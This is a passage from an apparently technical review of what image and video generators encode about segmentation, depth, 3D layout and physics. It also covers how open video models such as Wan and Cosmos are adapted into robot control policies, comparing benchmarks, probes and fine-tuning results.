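VideoMAE V2 and the small Wan make the fairest comparison because they are close in size. Wan is clearly ahead on average, though their relative errors on KITTI are nearly equal (0.105 and 0.099). V-JEPA is less than half the size of the small Wan and was not trained to produce pixels, which is a disadvantage in a test that requires predicting depth for each pixel.

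The paper presents the table as suggestive evidence that the generative objective matters, not only data or size. But the models were trained on different videos, and only Wan had captions. Separating these causes would require training all three methods on the same videos at the same size. Alrasheed and colleagues found that V-JEPA has an advantage in telling actions apart, but the table suggests that this advantage doesn't extend to every perception task.

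### Does tuning reveal an ability or teach it?

When Wang and colleagues trained Wan's network from random weights on the same fine-tuning data, it learned almost nothing. The more layers they copied from the trained generator, the better it did. The fine-tuning data alone therefore cannot explain GenCeption's results. However, a large network trained from random weights on a few thousand videos would probably fail at most tasks. The generator's earlier training was necessary, but it could have supplied general-purpose features that make depth estimation quick to learn, without giving the generator the ability to estimate depth.

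The small amount of fine-tuning data also suggests that Wan needed only a little adjustment. For depth, GenCeption used 1.23 million frames and VGGT-Ω about 600 million, almost 500 times as many, yet their average relative errors were 0.071 and 0.067. GenCeption's count leaves out all the video on which Alibaba first trained Wan, but VGGT-Ω also started from a pretrained image model. Jadon and colleagues' recipe is a much weaker example of efficiency, because it trained on 19.2 million examples, counting repeats.

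An ability that extends to kinds of object absent from the fine-tuning data is harder to attribute to fine-tuning. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash (2026), in *GEN2SEG*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on masks of indoor furnishings and cars only, then tested it on people, animals, paintings and X-rays of luggage. Their training rule requires the model to give each object a nearly uniform colour that differs from those of other objects, but does not specify which colours to use. In the test, a program picks a point in the middle of an object and selects the pixels with a similar colour. The table gives the average IoU in per cent. SAM, Meta's first general segmentation model, was trained on 1.1 billion masks of all kinds, while the other three models were trained only on the masks of furnishings and cars.

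| Test pictures | SAM | Stable Diffusion 2 | MAE-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, large objects of unmasked types | 57.0 | 57.6 | 44.6 | 35.0 |
| COCO, medium objects of unmasked types | 59.5 | 38.8 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| COCO, small objects of unmasked types | 56.9 | 8.5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Paintings (DRAM) | 50.2 | 48.2 | 34.3 | 29.4 |
| Luggage X-rays (PIDRay) | 44.2 | 30.9 | 21.6 | 14.9 |
| Wires and other fine structures (iShape) | 16.8 | 51.4 | 31.1 | 27.4 |

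The tuned generator matches SAM on large objects and paintings, and easily beats it on fine structures. It is poor at small objects, perhaps partly because it worked at a lower resolution. Fine-tuning took 29 hours on four graphics cards, or 116 GPU-hours, compared with about 17,400 GPU-hours to train SAM.

Several controls make the result more convincing. When trained on masks for only five types of object (books, chairs, lamps, tables and pillows), the generator still scored 47.6% on large objects, compared with 64.0% when trained on the full COCO training set, which includes the tested types. MAE-B learned by filling in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, without captions, so web pictures of segmentation masks cannot explain its success. Khangaonkar and Pirsiavash also fitted the same MAE network with a conventional mask-drawing stage and trained it on the same masks. That version scored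 below 3% on every test. Its new stage had been trained only on furniture and cars, whereas the original network kept its pretrained picture-making layers.

A generator trained on the rough polygons drawn by COCO's human annotators produced smooth edges that followed the objects, so some of its precision must have come from elsewhere. On a test of object boundaries, it scored 89.7 to SAM's 79.0 when only the most confident fifth of the edges were counted.

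The model still learned from the masks which groups of pixels people count as one object. Stable Diffusion had certainly seen people and animals in its original training, so only the masks were new. Even with these caveats, the experiment is good evidence that generators already separate objects internally.

FLUX.2 Klein 4B's rise on ReasonSeg, with its indirect descriptions, is much more ambiguous:

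| Version of FLUX.2 Klein 4B | Original queries, gIoU | Queries rewritten by Gemma 4, gIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 18.5 | 24.1 |
| Tuned on 2.1 million pairs | 41.2 | 67.9 |
| Tuned on 3.8 million pairs | 51.2 | 74.6 |

Rewriting "the place where piano players should sit" as a direct description of the stool removes most of the reasoning, but raises the untuned model's score by only 5.6 points. After tuning on the smaller mixture, the same change raises the score by 26.7 points. Either the untuned model could not find the stool even from a direct description, or it found the stool but failed to paint a proper mask. Format can matter this much, since one extra sentence about colours tripled Qwen's score in Di and colleagues' prompt test. But the tuning on the smaller mixture included roughly 2.5 million examples, counting repeats, of marking an object from a phrase, which is enough to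 teach the skill to a model that started out weak at it. Jadon and colleagues write that fine-tuning "has taught the model to segment".

Vision Banana started from a much stronger position than FLUX.2 Klein, which started at 18.5 on ReasonSeg. Jadon and colleagues cite tests by Di and colleagues in which Nano Banana Pro scored 70.2 with the original queries and no tuning. Vision Banana scored only nine points higher, at 79.3, and had Gemini's help. Google's claim that the ability was already present is right for this task, because a prompt is enough to show it, but this is weak evidence that the same is true of FLUX.2 Klein.

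Jadon and colleagues also have evidence that tuning changes more than the output format. They compared the 4B model's internal activations before and after tuning, using simple matching rules with no further training. The share of photographs in which the activations located an object rose from 39.3% to 47.6%, and the score for matching points between views of the same room rose from 27.6 to 40.7. If tuning had only taught the model how to paint its answers, its middle layers probably wouldn't have improved like this. The score for matching corresponding parts of different objects rose only slightly, from 57.8 to 59.4, though the untuned model was already ahead of DINOv3, which scored 56.1.

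The effect of fine-tuning therefore differs by task. Separating objects and ordering surfaces by distance look largely like latent capabilities, since fine-tuning brings them out with little data or little change to the network, and object separation carries over to object types that had no masks in the tuning data. The open models had to learn to match colours to a legend and to judge distance in metres, and Qwen had still not mastered judging distance after 100,000 updates. Finding an object from a phrase falls somewhere between, and in a small model such as FLUX.2 Klein 4B, fine-tuning probably taught much of this ability.

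## What do video models know about space and physics?

GenCeption's results suggest that Wan 2.1 already encoded a lot about space before fine-tuning. Unlike a photograph, a video can show near objects crossing the picture faster than distant ones as the camera moves sideways, and dropped or colliding objects following regular paths. A generator that reproduces these patterns may have learned something about the layout of scenes and the laws of motion, or it may have learned only what such clips usually look like.

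### Reading 3D structure from frozen models

In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for spatial information inside released models. They trained a small probe on each model's frozen activations for four frames of a real video, leaving the generators' prompts empty. The probe estimated the depth of every pixel, the position of every visible point in one shared 3D space, and the camera's movement between frames.

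For each pair of frames, the camera score uses the larger of two angular errors, one in the camera's rotation and one in its direction of travel. A pair with no error scores 1, a pair 6 degrees off scores 0.8, and a pair 30 or more degrees off scores 0. Point errors are in relative units because the scoring removes each scene's overall scale. CO3Dv2 videos circle a single object, and DL3DV has large, cluttered scenes.

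| Model under the probe | CO3Dv2, point error | CO3Dv2, camera score | DL3DV, point error | DL3DV, camera score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (single images) | 0.559 | 0.508 | 2.814 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA (video, not a generator) | 0.439 | 0.619 | 1.576 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX (open generator) | 0.485 | 0.569 | 1.748 | 0.486 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 (open generator) | 0.391 | 0.643 | 1.306 | 0.607 |
| Wan 2.1 14B (open generator) | 0.284 | 0.736 | 1.051 | 0.660 |
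| Fast3R (3D specialist) | 0.262 | 0.769 | 1.379 | 0.637 |

DINOv2 processes each frame separately, so the probe has to infer how the frames fit together. DINOv2's low scores on DL3DV show that the probe can't do this well alone, and that Wan's activations contain much of the information it needs. Fast3R, whose training data included CO3D but not DL3DV, beat Wan only on CO3D. This doesn't make Wan a better reconstruction tool, because both probes were trained on other DL3DV scenes before the test. The table compares what the activations contain, not what each model can do as released.

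The labels are a weakness because Huang and colleagues generated them with VGGT, another 3D specialist, which had access to every frame of each video. A good score therefore means agreement with VGGT, including any mistakes. The probe also has four attention blocks, so it can do far more computation of its own than the linear probes that Chen and colleagues used on Stable Diffusion.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the information is useful by training VGGT's design from scratch on both datasets, once with its usual DINO features and once with frozen Wan features. On DL3DV, the Wan version had a point error of 1.034, compared with 2.751 for the DINO version, and a camera score of 0.686, compared with 0.363. The training sets were small, which favours features that already contain 3D information, so Wan's advantage might shrink with the much larger collections that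 specialists normally use.

Bigger generators did not always do better. Wan's point error was 23% lower at 14 billion parameters than at 1.3 billion, but CogVideoX's was 2% higher at 5 billion than at 2 billion. Alibaba also trained the larger Wan on additional high-quality video, so its advantage may come partly from the data.

Later studies support the main finding and show what is missing. *Gen4U* (2026) reports a depth error (AbsRel) of 0.075 on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, using a frozen video diffusion model. The previous best for frozen video features was 0.084. According to *VG3R* (2026), a video generator captures depth and camera motion, but not in the form that 3D reconstruction requires. Its depth output is inverse depth, normalised for each clip, and lacks the offset needed to recover the scene's shape. For objects 1, 2 and 4 metres away, the true inverse depths are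 1, 0.5 and 0.25. If every value comes out 0.2 too low, the distances become 1.25, 3.3 and 20 metres, and rescaling the scene cannot correct them. *VG3R* adds a module that predicts one offset for the whole clip from the generator's activations.

A probe might also rely on 2D visual cues that correlate with camera position, rather than on a representation of the 3D scene. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) tested this by training linear probes on a limited range of viewing directions and then testing them on directions outside that range. The probes kept working for seven of eight frozen models, while decoders that used only the visible geometry failed. The seven included models that do not generate images, so models can learn this spatial information without learning to generate images. *Probing Spatial State Representations in Visual Foundation Models* (2026) reports that models with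 similar depth scores can differ widely on other spatial tests.

### Comparing generated motion with real film

Physics is harder to test than layout because the model has to predict what happens next. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025) introduced the Physics-IQ benchmark to test this in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* They filmed 66 small experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, twice each from three angles. A model receives the first three seconds of a clip, or only the last frame of those three seconds, and generates the next five seconds.

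The score compares the generated clip with the real one in four ways. The second real take sets the ceiling, since even identical set-ups never play out in exactly the same way. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, revised the calculation so that each clip has its own score:

$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\left(1, \frac{r_{\text{MSE}}}{v_{\text{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{M} \min\left(1, \frac{v_M}{r_M}\right)\right]$$

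Here $v$ compares the generated clip with the first real take, and $r$ compares the two real takes. MSE is the mean squared pixel error, and $M$ runs over three overlap measures. A made-up pendulum clip might score as follows:

| Measure | Generated against real | Real against real | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where things move | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Where and when they move | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
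| Where and how much they move | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Squared pixel error | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.20 |

The average score is 0.36 out of 1. A video of a pendulum swinging through the right area at the wrong speed could get a similar score.

In the original test, Google's VideoPoet came first among eight models with 29.5 points. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0, although its clips looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues showed Gemini 1.5 Pro a real clip beside one of Sora's, it identified the generated one only 55.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They found no significant correlation between realism and physics scores, but eight models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

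A clip can look realistic and still be physically impossible, because a viewer can judge much of its realism from single frames, while physics depends on how the frames follow one another. In one test, a burning match moves down towards a glass of water. Runway Gen 3 continued the clip by making a candle appear, which the match then lit. The sequence was impossible even though every frame was sharp and believable. Lumiere, another Google model, turned a red pool table green as soon as it began to generate, presumably because most pool tables in its training videos were green. The training loss probably contributes to such errors too, since a small object in the wrong place adds little to it.

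But low scores can have causes other than bad physics. Sora often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, and the benchmark counts all the resulting change as motion. Rädsch and colleagues found faults in more than half of the 198 test clips, including wrong or vague prompts and recorded movement unrelated to the experiment. They removed that movement from the reference clips and rewrote the prompts, then tested three open-weight and three closed models.

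| Model | Original test | Revised scoring, original prompts | Revised scoring, rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 (open) | 35.4 | 34.8 | 32.2 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 (open) | 29.7 | 31.7 | 33.4 |
| Cosmos3-Nano (open) | 21.7 | 23.3 | 29.1 |
| Grok Imagine Video (closed) | 32.9 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Sora 2 (closed) | 12.7 | 15.7 | 26.5 |
| P-Video (closed) | 22.5 | 23.8 | 25.3 |

Better prompts raised Sora 2's score by more than ten points, largely by stopping unwanted camera movement. Wan 2.2 was the only model that did worse with them. Rädsch and colleagues rank it third, but it ties with Grok for first place when given the prompts that suit it best. On this benchmark, the open models of early 2026 were as good as the closed ones in the comparison.

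Sora 2 also illustrates why researchers prefer open weights. With the original prompts and revised scoring, it scored 40.6 in a single run in October 2025 and 15.7 in April 2026. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the earlier version to see what changed, but anyone can still download Wan 2.2.

Most of these models cannot reach a score of 100, however well they model physics, because a still frame of a rolling ball does not show how fast the ball is moving. All six models in the revised test started from a still frame. VideoPoet scored 29.5 when it received several frames and 20.3 when it received one. Rädsch and colleagues tried to make up for the missing information by adding hints to the prompts, for instance that a tennis ball hits the duck. But a prompt that describes the outcome would spoil the test. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that a model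 might make an apple fall only because the prompt says it falls. Rädsch and colleagues required that a person be able to predict the result from the prompt and the frame, without the prompt giving it away.

*Apple-π* (2026), a newer benchmark, separates cases that involve one physical law from cases that combine several. Models generally did worse when several laws applied in turn, as when a ball rolls down a ramp and then hits a block, and its speed at the bottom has to carry over into the collision. The models also did worse on real footage than on simulations governed by the same laws.

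### Does a model prefer possible events?

A model might represent physics better than its finished videos suggest. *LikePhys* (Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues, 2025) tests a model's knowledge of physics without having it generate videos. It adapts the denoising-error method that Li and colleagues used to choose between two captions for one picture, and instead compares two videos under one caption.

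Take a dropped ball. The experimenters use Blender, a 3D animation program, to render two clips with the same ball, floor, lighting and camera. In one, the ball bounces to a plausible height. In the other, it bounces higher than the point it fell from. They measure the model's denoising error on both clips, using the same noise for each, and average it over ten noise levels. Three levels are enough to show the idea, with invented numbers:

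| Noise level | Error, possible bounce | Error, impossible bounce |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.110 | 0.112 |
| Medium | 0.240 | 0.251 |
| High | 0.530 | 0.525 |
| Average | 0.293 | 0.296 |

The possible bounce has the lower average error, so the model gets this pair right. If the averages were equal or reversed, the pair would count as a mistake. Each scenario has ten variations with different objects or settings, and within each variation every possible clip is paired with every impossible one. Two possible and three impossible clips make six pairs, so two mistakes give an error rate of 33%, compared with 50% for guessing.

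Yuan and colleagues tested 12 open models on 12 scenarios. Here are the error rates, in per cent, of the four best models on five of those scenarios.

| Model | Pendulum | Falling droplet | Dropped ball | Sliding block | River | Average of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan T2V | 21.7 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 25.0 | 68.0 | 43.6 |
| Wan 2.1 14B | 13.3 | 15.0 | 56.7 | 61.7 | 64.0 | 43.8 |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 31.7 | 21.7 | 50.0 | 51.7 | 68.0 | 43.8 |
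| LTX v0.9.5 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 58.3 | 35.0 | 40.0 | 44.7 |

The averages are only slightly better than guessing, but accuracy varies widely between physical scenarios. Wan is usually right about pendulums and droplets but wrong more often than not about a dropped ball, one of the simplest cases in mechanics.

Some error rates are well above the 50% expected from guessing, so ignorance of physics can't explain them. Mochi, another open model, preferred the impossible clip in 84.4% of the pairs that showed an object hitting a pyramid. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an impossible event can be visually simpler, and so easier to denoise. Visual differences could also make an error rate misleadingly low. Some impossible clips contain objects that teleport or frames in scrambled order, and these could be hard to denoise merely because the motion is jerky. A low error rate on such pairs could reflect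 a preference for smooth motion rather than a grasp of mechanics.

To check the error rates, Yuan and colleagues had people rate the physics of videos that the same models generated. The ranking by error rate agreed moderately with the human ranking, with a Kendall correlation of 0.44. Without ties, that would mean agreement on about 72% of model pairs. An automatic judge called VideoPhy reached 0.39. The effects of model size also match those found with the 3D probes, a very different method. The larger Wan had a lower error rate than the smaller one (43.8% against 48.0%). CogVideoX was again the exception, with a slightly higher error rate at 5 billion parameters than at 2 billion (49.8% against 48.2%).

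Probes on a video model's hidden states detect more physical information than its denoising error does. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026), linear probes on small versions of Wan, CogVideoX and LTX distinguished plausible from implausible clips at least as well as probes on models built to represent video. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) used simulated scenes with known values to look for speed, direction, momentum and gravitational acceleration in Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. It concludes that the transformer builds up physical information during denoising and does not simply copy it from the input. The gap between the two methods makes sense because a probe learns from labels to pick out one signal, while the denoising error mixes physics with texture, lighting and everything else in the clip. However, a signal that a probe can read may have no effect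 on the video the model generates.

### Veo 3 and chain-of-frames

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) made the broadest claims for video models in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*. They gave Google's hosted Veo 3 a starting picture and an instruction, and repeated many of the tests with its predecessor, Veo 2. Their 18,384 videos cover 62 tasks that they judged by eye and seven that they scored.

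Language models often solve problems better when they write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. Wiedemer and colleagues propose that a video model can work in a similar way by changing a picture one frame at a time, for example by sliding a red dot through a maze. They call this chain-of-frames. The comparison is loose for diffusion models like Wan, which denoise all the frames of a clip together and so don't finish computing the dot's first move before starting on its last.

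| Task | Veo 3, best of ten attempts | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining edges in 50 photographs (score from 0 to 1) | 0.77 | 0.90 for a specialist |
| Segmenting 50 photographs with one to three large objects (mIoU) | 0.74 | 0.73 for Nano Banana, an image model |
| Lining up the right number of animals | 93% | 69% for guessing |
| Solving a 5×5 maze | 78% | 14% for Veo 2 |

These scores count only the best of ten videos generated for each picture, which can make a weak ability look strong. The animal pictures contain between one and nine animals, so a random guess is right one time in nine, but at least one of ten guesses is right with probability $1 - (8/9)^{10}$, or 69%. Similarly, a model with a 14% chance of solving any given maze on each attempt would solve 78% of mazes within ten attempts.

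Whether it is fair to allow ten attempts depends on the task. A program can check that the dot in a maze video reaches the goal without crossing a wall, even without being given the solution, so a user could generate ten videos and keep one that works. But picking the best of ten segmentation masks this way would require already having the true mask.

The segmentation score also uses the best frame. The researchers compare each video's frames with the correct segmentation and keep the highest score. They report the last frame's score too. A user could choose that frame in advance, but its score may understate the model's ability because Veo tends to keep animating after it has finished the task. The model's ability lies between the two scores. Veo scored 0.74 when the prompt asked for a green background and 0.66 when it asked for white, possibly because green screens are common in video.

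A language model rewrites Veo's prompts, as it does for some other hosted generators, and Wiedemer and colleagues acknowledge that this rewriter probably solved the sudokus. They found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes, a symmetry task or a robot-navigation task from the picture alone, so the rewriter is an unlikely source of those results. They did not run this check for every task.

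*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* used 12 videos for each of the 62 tasks judged by eye and counted any success rate above zero as a sign of ability. Veo burst numbered bubbles in the right order in one of the 12 videos. On visual analogies that required rotating or reflecting an object, it did worse than chance, and taking a majority vote over several attempts lowered its score further. The paper's first version said that video models "are on a path" to becoming general vision models, but the conference version softened this to "may be". Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, found promising results over short spans but weak long-term causal reasoning and geometry, and judged Veo 3 "not yet reliable" by itself.

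With open models, researchers have mostly studied what tuning adds. *Thinking in Frames* (2026) trained the 5-billion-parameter Wan 2.2 on regular mazes. The tuned model could solve some irregular mazes with unfamiliar backgrounds, and even moved the icon diagonally, which suggests it learned more than a fixed set of routes. In other videos the icon crossed walls, vanished or jumped to a new place. As with GenCeption, success after tuning does not show that the released model could already do the task.

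Tuning also needs a reliable way to tell good videos from bad ones. *Wan-R1* (2026), which trains Wan on mazes by reinforcement learning, shows a case where a vision-language model gave a maze video with visible glitches a perfect score. A generator trained on such scores could raise them without solving more mazes. Tracking the moving object and comparing its path with the correct one avoids this.

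### Physical laws or familiar cases?

These tests cannot settle whether a generator has learned a physical law, because its training data are unknown. Kang, Yue and colleagues therefore trained their own video diffusion models from scratch on simple simulations in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), much as Park and colleagues did with pictures of circles. Separate sets of simulations showed a ball rolling at constant speed, two balls colliding, and a ball falling along a curve. Each model received the first three frames, enough to work out the speed, and had to continue the video.

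After training on three million videos of the rolling ball, the largest model in the main comparison had an average speed error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. This is close to the 0.010 error that comes from measuring speed from pixels in the true videos. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. Neither a hundred times more data nor larger models reliably reduced this error.

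Kang and colleagues explain this as the model copying the most similar training example. A model trained only on fast balls, with mirrored clips so that they moved in both directions, sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction after the opening frames. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball, as if colour mattered more than shape in deciding which example to follow.

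The models did much better on new combinations of familiar things. In a second simulator, each scene had a red ball and four of eight kinds of object, which makes 70 possible combinations. Kang and colleagues held back ten of these for testing. When they increased the training set from 6 combinations to 60, the share of test videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. The number of training videos also rose tenfold, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the result helps explain why commercial generators do so well on everyday scenes, most of which recombine things that are common on film.

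These models were small, with at most 456 million parameters, and were not trained on ordinary video, so the results may not apply to larger video generators. Wan 2.1 has up to 14 billion parameters, and if its training footage was varied enough, it would cover most everyday speeds. The model would then need to extrapolate less often, but this would not show that it can. *What about gravity in video generation?* (2025) tested a large pretrained model, OpenSora, after fine-tuning it on simulated falls, throws and slides. Its acceleration error nearly doubled when heights were greater, throws faster and ramps steeper than in the fine-tuning data. Further training that rewarded constant acceleration, as Newton's laws require, reduced errors inside and outside the range of that data.

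*Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) presents LDR as the first video world model to extrapolate learned motion beyond its training data. LDR uses a separate component to work out how a scene changes, and the paper leaves real-world scenes to future work. Both replies weaken the idea that video models can never extrapolate, but both had to add something to ordinary video training, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' conclusion that scale alone is not enough. *PhysWeep* (2026) offers a way to test whether released generators can extrapolate. The test requests a physical value, such as an unusual strength of gravity, measures that value in the resulting video, and checks whether the output stays at the edge of the familiar range.

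The claim about space therefore holds for the best open video models. Their activations contain the relative layout of a scene and the movement of the camera, though extracting these requires a separately trained model, and recovering distances in metres requires extra information. The claim that they can predict familiar motion holds only in part. Kang and colleagues' models did so almost perfectly in a toy world, but on real footage the best open generators score about a third as high as a second recording of the same experiment. Newer open models such as MiniMax H3 may well do better. There is no good evidence that ordinary video training has taught any of these models a general physical law, and the controlled experiments are evidence against it.

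## Can open video models be turned into robot controllers?

Since late 2025, several groups have trained open video models to control real robots. To pick up a cup, a robot arm's controller doesn't need a general law of physics. It only has to predict the next second or two of a familiar kind of movement, which is what video models do best. None of the groups relied on prompting alone, because videos contain no motor commands and the models have to learn these from recordings of robots.

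The best-known example is NVIDIA's DreamZero, which is built on the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1 that animates a still picture (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*). Robot control is an unadvertised capability of Wan, which Alibaba offers for making video, and of CogVideoX, another general video generator. Controllers based on Cosmos also show how the methods work, but their capability is advertised, because NVIDIA publishes that family of open video models for robots and other machines.

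### Two routes from video to movement

Let $O$ be the coming video frames, $A$ the coming motor commands, and $C$ what the robot has to go on: recent camera images, its joint positions and an instruction. The probability of a future splits into two factors:

$$p(O, A \mid C) = p(O \mid C)\; p(A \mid O, C)$$

The first factor is video prediction, which the generator already does. The second is inverse dynamics, or working out the commands that would produce a given change in the picture. If the gripper is two centimetres further left in the next frame and its fingers have closed, the commands must have been to move left and grip.

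One route gives each factor its own model. The system in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control* (2025) generates a video of the whole task and extracts the movements afterwards. Pai, Achenbach and colleagues (2025), in *mimic-video*, found a shortcut. They put pure noise where the future frames would go, run Cosmos-Predict2 once, and train a small second network to turn the activations of a middle layer into commands. In their simulated tests, this worked better than letting the video become clear, perhaps because finished predictions contain errors that the second network did not meet in training. (Several of the researchers belong to mimic robotics, Black Forest Labs' partner on the FLUX 3 robot model.)

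Pai and colleagues also tested the second network on activations from real recordings of what happened next. It succeeded almost every time, even when the video model had never trained on footage of that robot. Most failures therefore came from predicting the wrong future rather than from recovering the commands. Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in DreamZero, which usually carries out whatever its video shows, including any mistakes.

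The other route trains one network to predict both the video and the robot's commands. DreamZero applies flow matching to the compressed video and the commands together and minimises the sum of their squared errors. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) does this without adding any layers to the video model. It fills blank compressed frames with copies of the command values so that the model can denoise them like images.

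According to the survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026), each route has a weakness. Inverse dynamics fails if the predicted video lacks the necessary detail, while a joint model has to balance video quality against command accuracy.

### One control cycle

DreamZero turns camera images into movement in five steps:

1. A program joins the views from the robot's cameras into a single frame, and the autoencoder compresses it. Other encoders process the instruction and the joint positions.
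2. Starting from noise, the denoiser produces the next 1.6 seconds of compressed video together with 48 motor commands.
3. The program discards the video and smooths the commands, which would otherwise make the arm jitter.
4. The robot carries out 30 commands a second while the denoiser works on the next set.
5. Real camera frames replace the predicted ones in the model's memory, so errors in the video do not build up.

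The second step takes too long. On a single data-centre processor, an unoptimised version needed 5.7 seconds to plan 1.6 seconds of movement, so the robot would have stood still for about four seconds between plans. Ye and colleagues reduced the delay to 0.15 seconds, or about seven plans a second, on two of NVIDIA's GB200 processors. They split the work between processors, reused predictions that had barely changed, lowered the numerical precision and retrained the model to need only one denoising step. Average progress on a table-clearing task was 83% with four denoising steps and 74% with one, though the margins of error overlap.

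Even a delay of 0.15 seconds spans four or five commands, so the first commands in each plan are out of date when it arrives. *OpenWAM* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy, in which the software requests a new plan before the old one runs out, then skips the commands whose time has passed.

In *TAPESTRY*, Collins, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid generating video at run time. They convert each command into something shaped like a patch of compressed video and train the 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX to denoise commands with or without accompanying video. On an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, TAPESTRY planned 16 commands in 0.084 seconds and used 9 GB of memory. A 5-billion-parameter DreamZero took 3.7 seconds on the same card, even after Collins and colleagues had sped it up.

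TAPESTRY reports a side effect of starting from a video generator. Extra denoising steps, which normally sharpen a picture, made the robot's movements jerkier. The last steps of video generation add fine detail, and smooth arm movements have very little of it. TAPESTRY therefore uses a single denoising step, starting from pure noise.

### Comparison with policies built on vision-language models

A policy is the program that chooses a robot's movements. The main rivals to video-based policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model trained on pictures and text instead of video. These are the developers' own comparisons:

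| System and test | Robot data | Video-based policy | VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamZero, 10 familiar tasks in new places (average progress) | About 500 hours | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| DreamZero, 10 unfamiliar tasks (average progress) | The same | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| mimic-video, simulated table-top tasks (success) | 50 demonstrations per task | 93.9% | 85.9% |
| Cosmos Policy, simulated kitchen tasks (success) | 50 demonstrations per task | 67.1% | 66.4%, with 300 demonstrations |

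The unfamiliar tasks included ironing, painting and untying shoelaces. DreamZero outperformed the VLAs in the table even though they had already trained on thousands of hours of data from other robots. VLAs without that earlier training made almost no progress.

But average progress gives credit for partly finished tasks. On a second robot, DreamZero averaged 49% progress on unfamiliar tasks but completed 9 of 40 attempts (22.5%). The two VLAs completed 5 and 3. After further training on folding shirts and clearing tables, DreamZero also did no better than the best VLA at those tasks.

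The mimic-video comparison is the best controlled. Pai and colleagues gave both systems the same kind of action network and the same robot data, so the difference comes mostly from the starting model. The video-based version needed only a tenth of the action data to match the VLA's best score. (A different VLA, with extra training on other robots, reached 96.9% on these tasks.)

On real hardware, mimic-video controlled two arms with human-like hands. It tuned the video model on 200 hours of robot footage, but trained the action networks on only 1.6 hours of demonstrations for sorting packages and 2.2 hours for packing a tape measure. It succeeded in 93% of attempts at sorting and 72% at packing, compared with 74.1% and 42.6% for a conventional policy with four more cameras.

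### What the video pretraining contributes

The simplest test is to train the same network from random weights. In the table, LIBERO is a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and LIBERO-Long is the subset with longer tasks.

| Base model and test | Random weights | Pretrained on video | Then on robot video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2, LIBERO-Long | 20.0% | 68.4% | 97.8% |
| CogVideoX, LIBERO with no commands for the tested tasks | 58% | 76% | – |
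| Cosmos-Predict2, LIBERO | 94.6% | 98.5% | – |
| Cosmos-Predict2, folding real shirts | 80.8 | 99.5 | – |

The first row is from Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), whose *OpenWAM* is separate from Wang and colleagues' project of the same name. The second row is from Collins and colleagues, and the last two are from *Cosmos Policy*, which scores shirt folding out of 100 by how much of the task the robot completed.

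Pretraining helped every time, but the gain ranged from 4 points to 48. Training time explains part of this variation. Yu and colleagues trained on the tasks for only 10,000 updates of ten examples each, which is very little for a network that starts with random weights. Collins and colleagues measured a gain of 45 points after a short run, but 18 once the versions with and without pretraining had both stopped improving. So a good part of the benefit, though not all of it, is faster learning.

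Yu and colleagues also didn't train a network from random weights on their robot footage, so their results don't measure how much Wan adds when such footage is plentiful. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. A 14-billion-parameter network trained only on robot videos had an error of 0.40 when predicting unseen ones, compared with 0.13 for the same network starting from Wan. The difference is large, but the error measures prediction rather than whether a robot finishes its task.

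Larger generators also seem to make better controllers, most clearly in unfamiliar settings. Wang and colleagues trained four starting models with the same recipe and tested them in scenes that resembled the training scenes. Success rose from Wan's 1.3-billion-parameter version through a 2-billion Cosmos model to Wan's 5-billion and 14-billion versions, but the last two were only 1.4 points apart. The gap was wider when Ye and colleagues tested DreamZero on easy tasks in new surroundings, where the 14-billion version made 50% progress and the 5-billion version 21%. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, the general-purpose Wan models had no obvious disadvantage against Cosmos, the robotics model, although no two models were the same size.

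Researchers disagree about whether a robot needs to generate predicted video at run time or only needs a network trained to predict video. *Fast-WAM* (2026) reports that skipping video prediction at run time reduces performance only slightly, while removing it from training reduces performance much more. *iWAM* (2026) retested that design and found that it performed comparably on familiar tasks but much worse on unseen tasks and environments. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), generating the video raised the success rate from 73% to 82%. The evidence now favours the view that predicted video helps most where the robot has least experience, the same cases that make video pretraining attractive. TAPESTRY is a partial exception, because it handled some new objects without generating video.

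### What the robot data contributes

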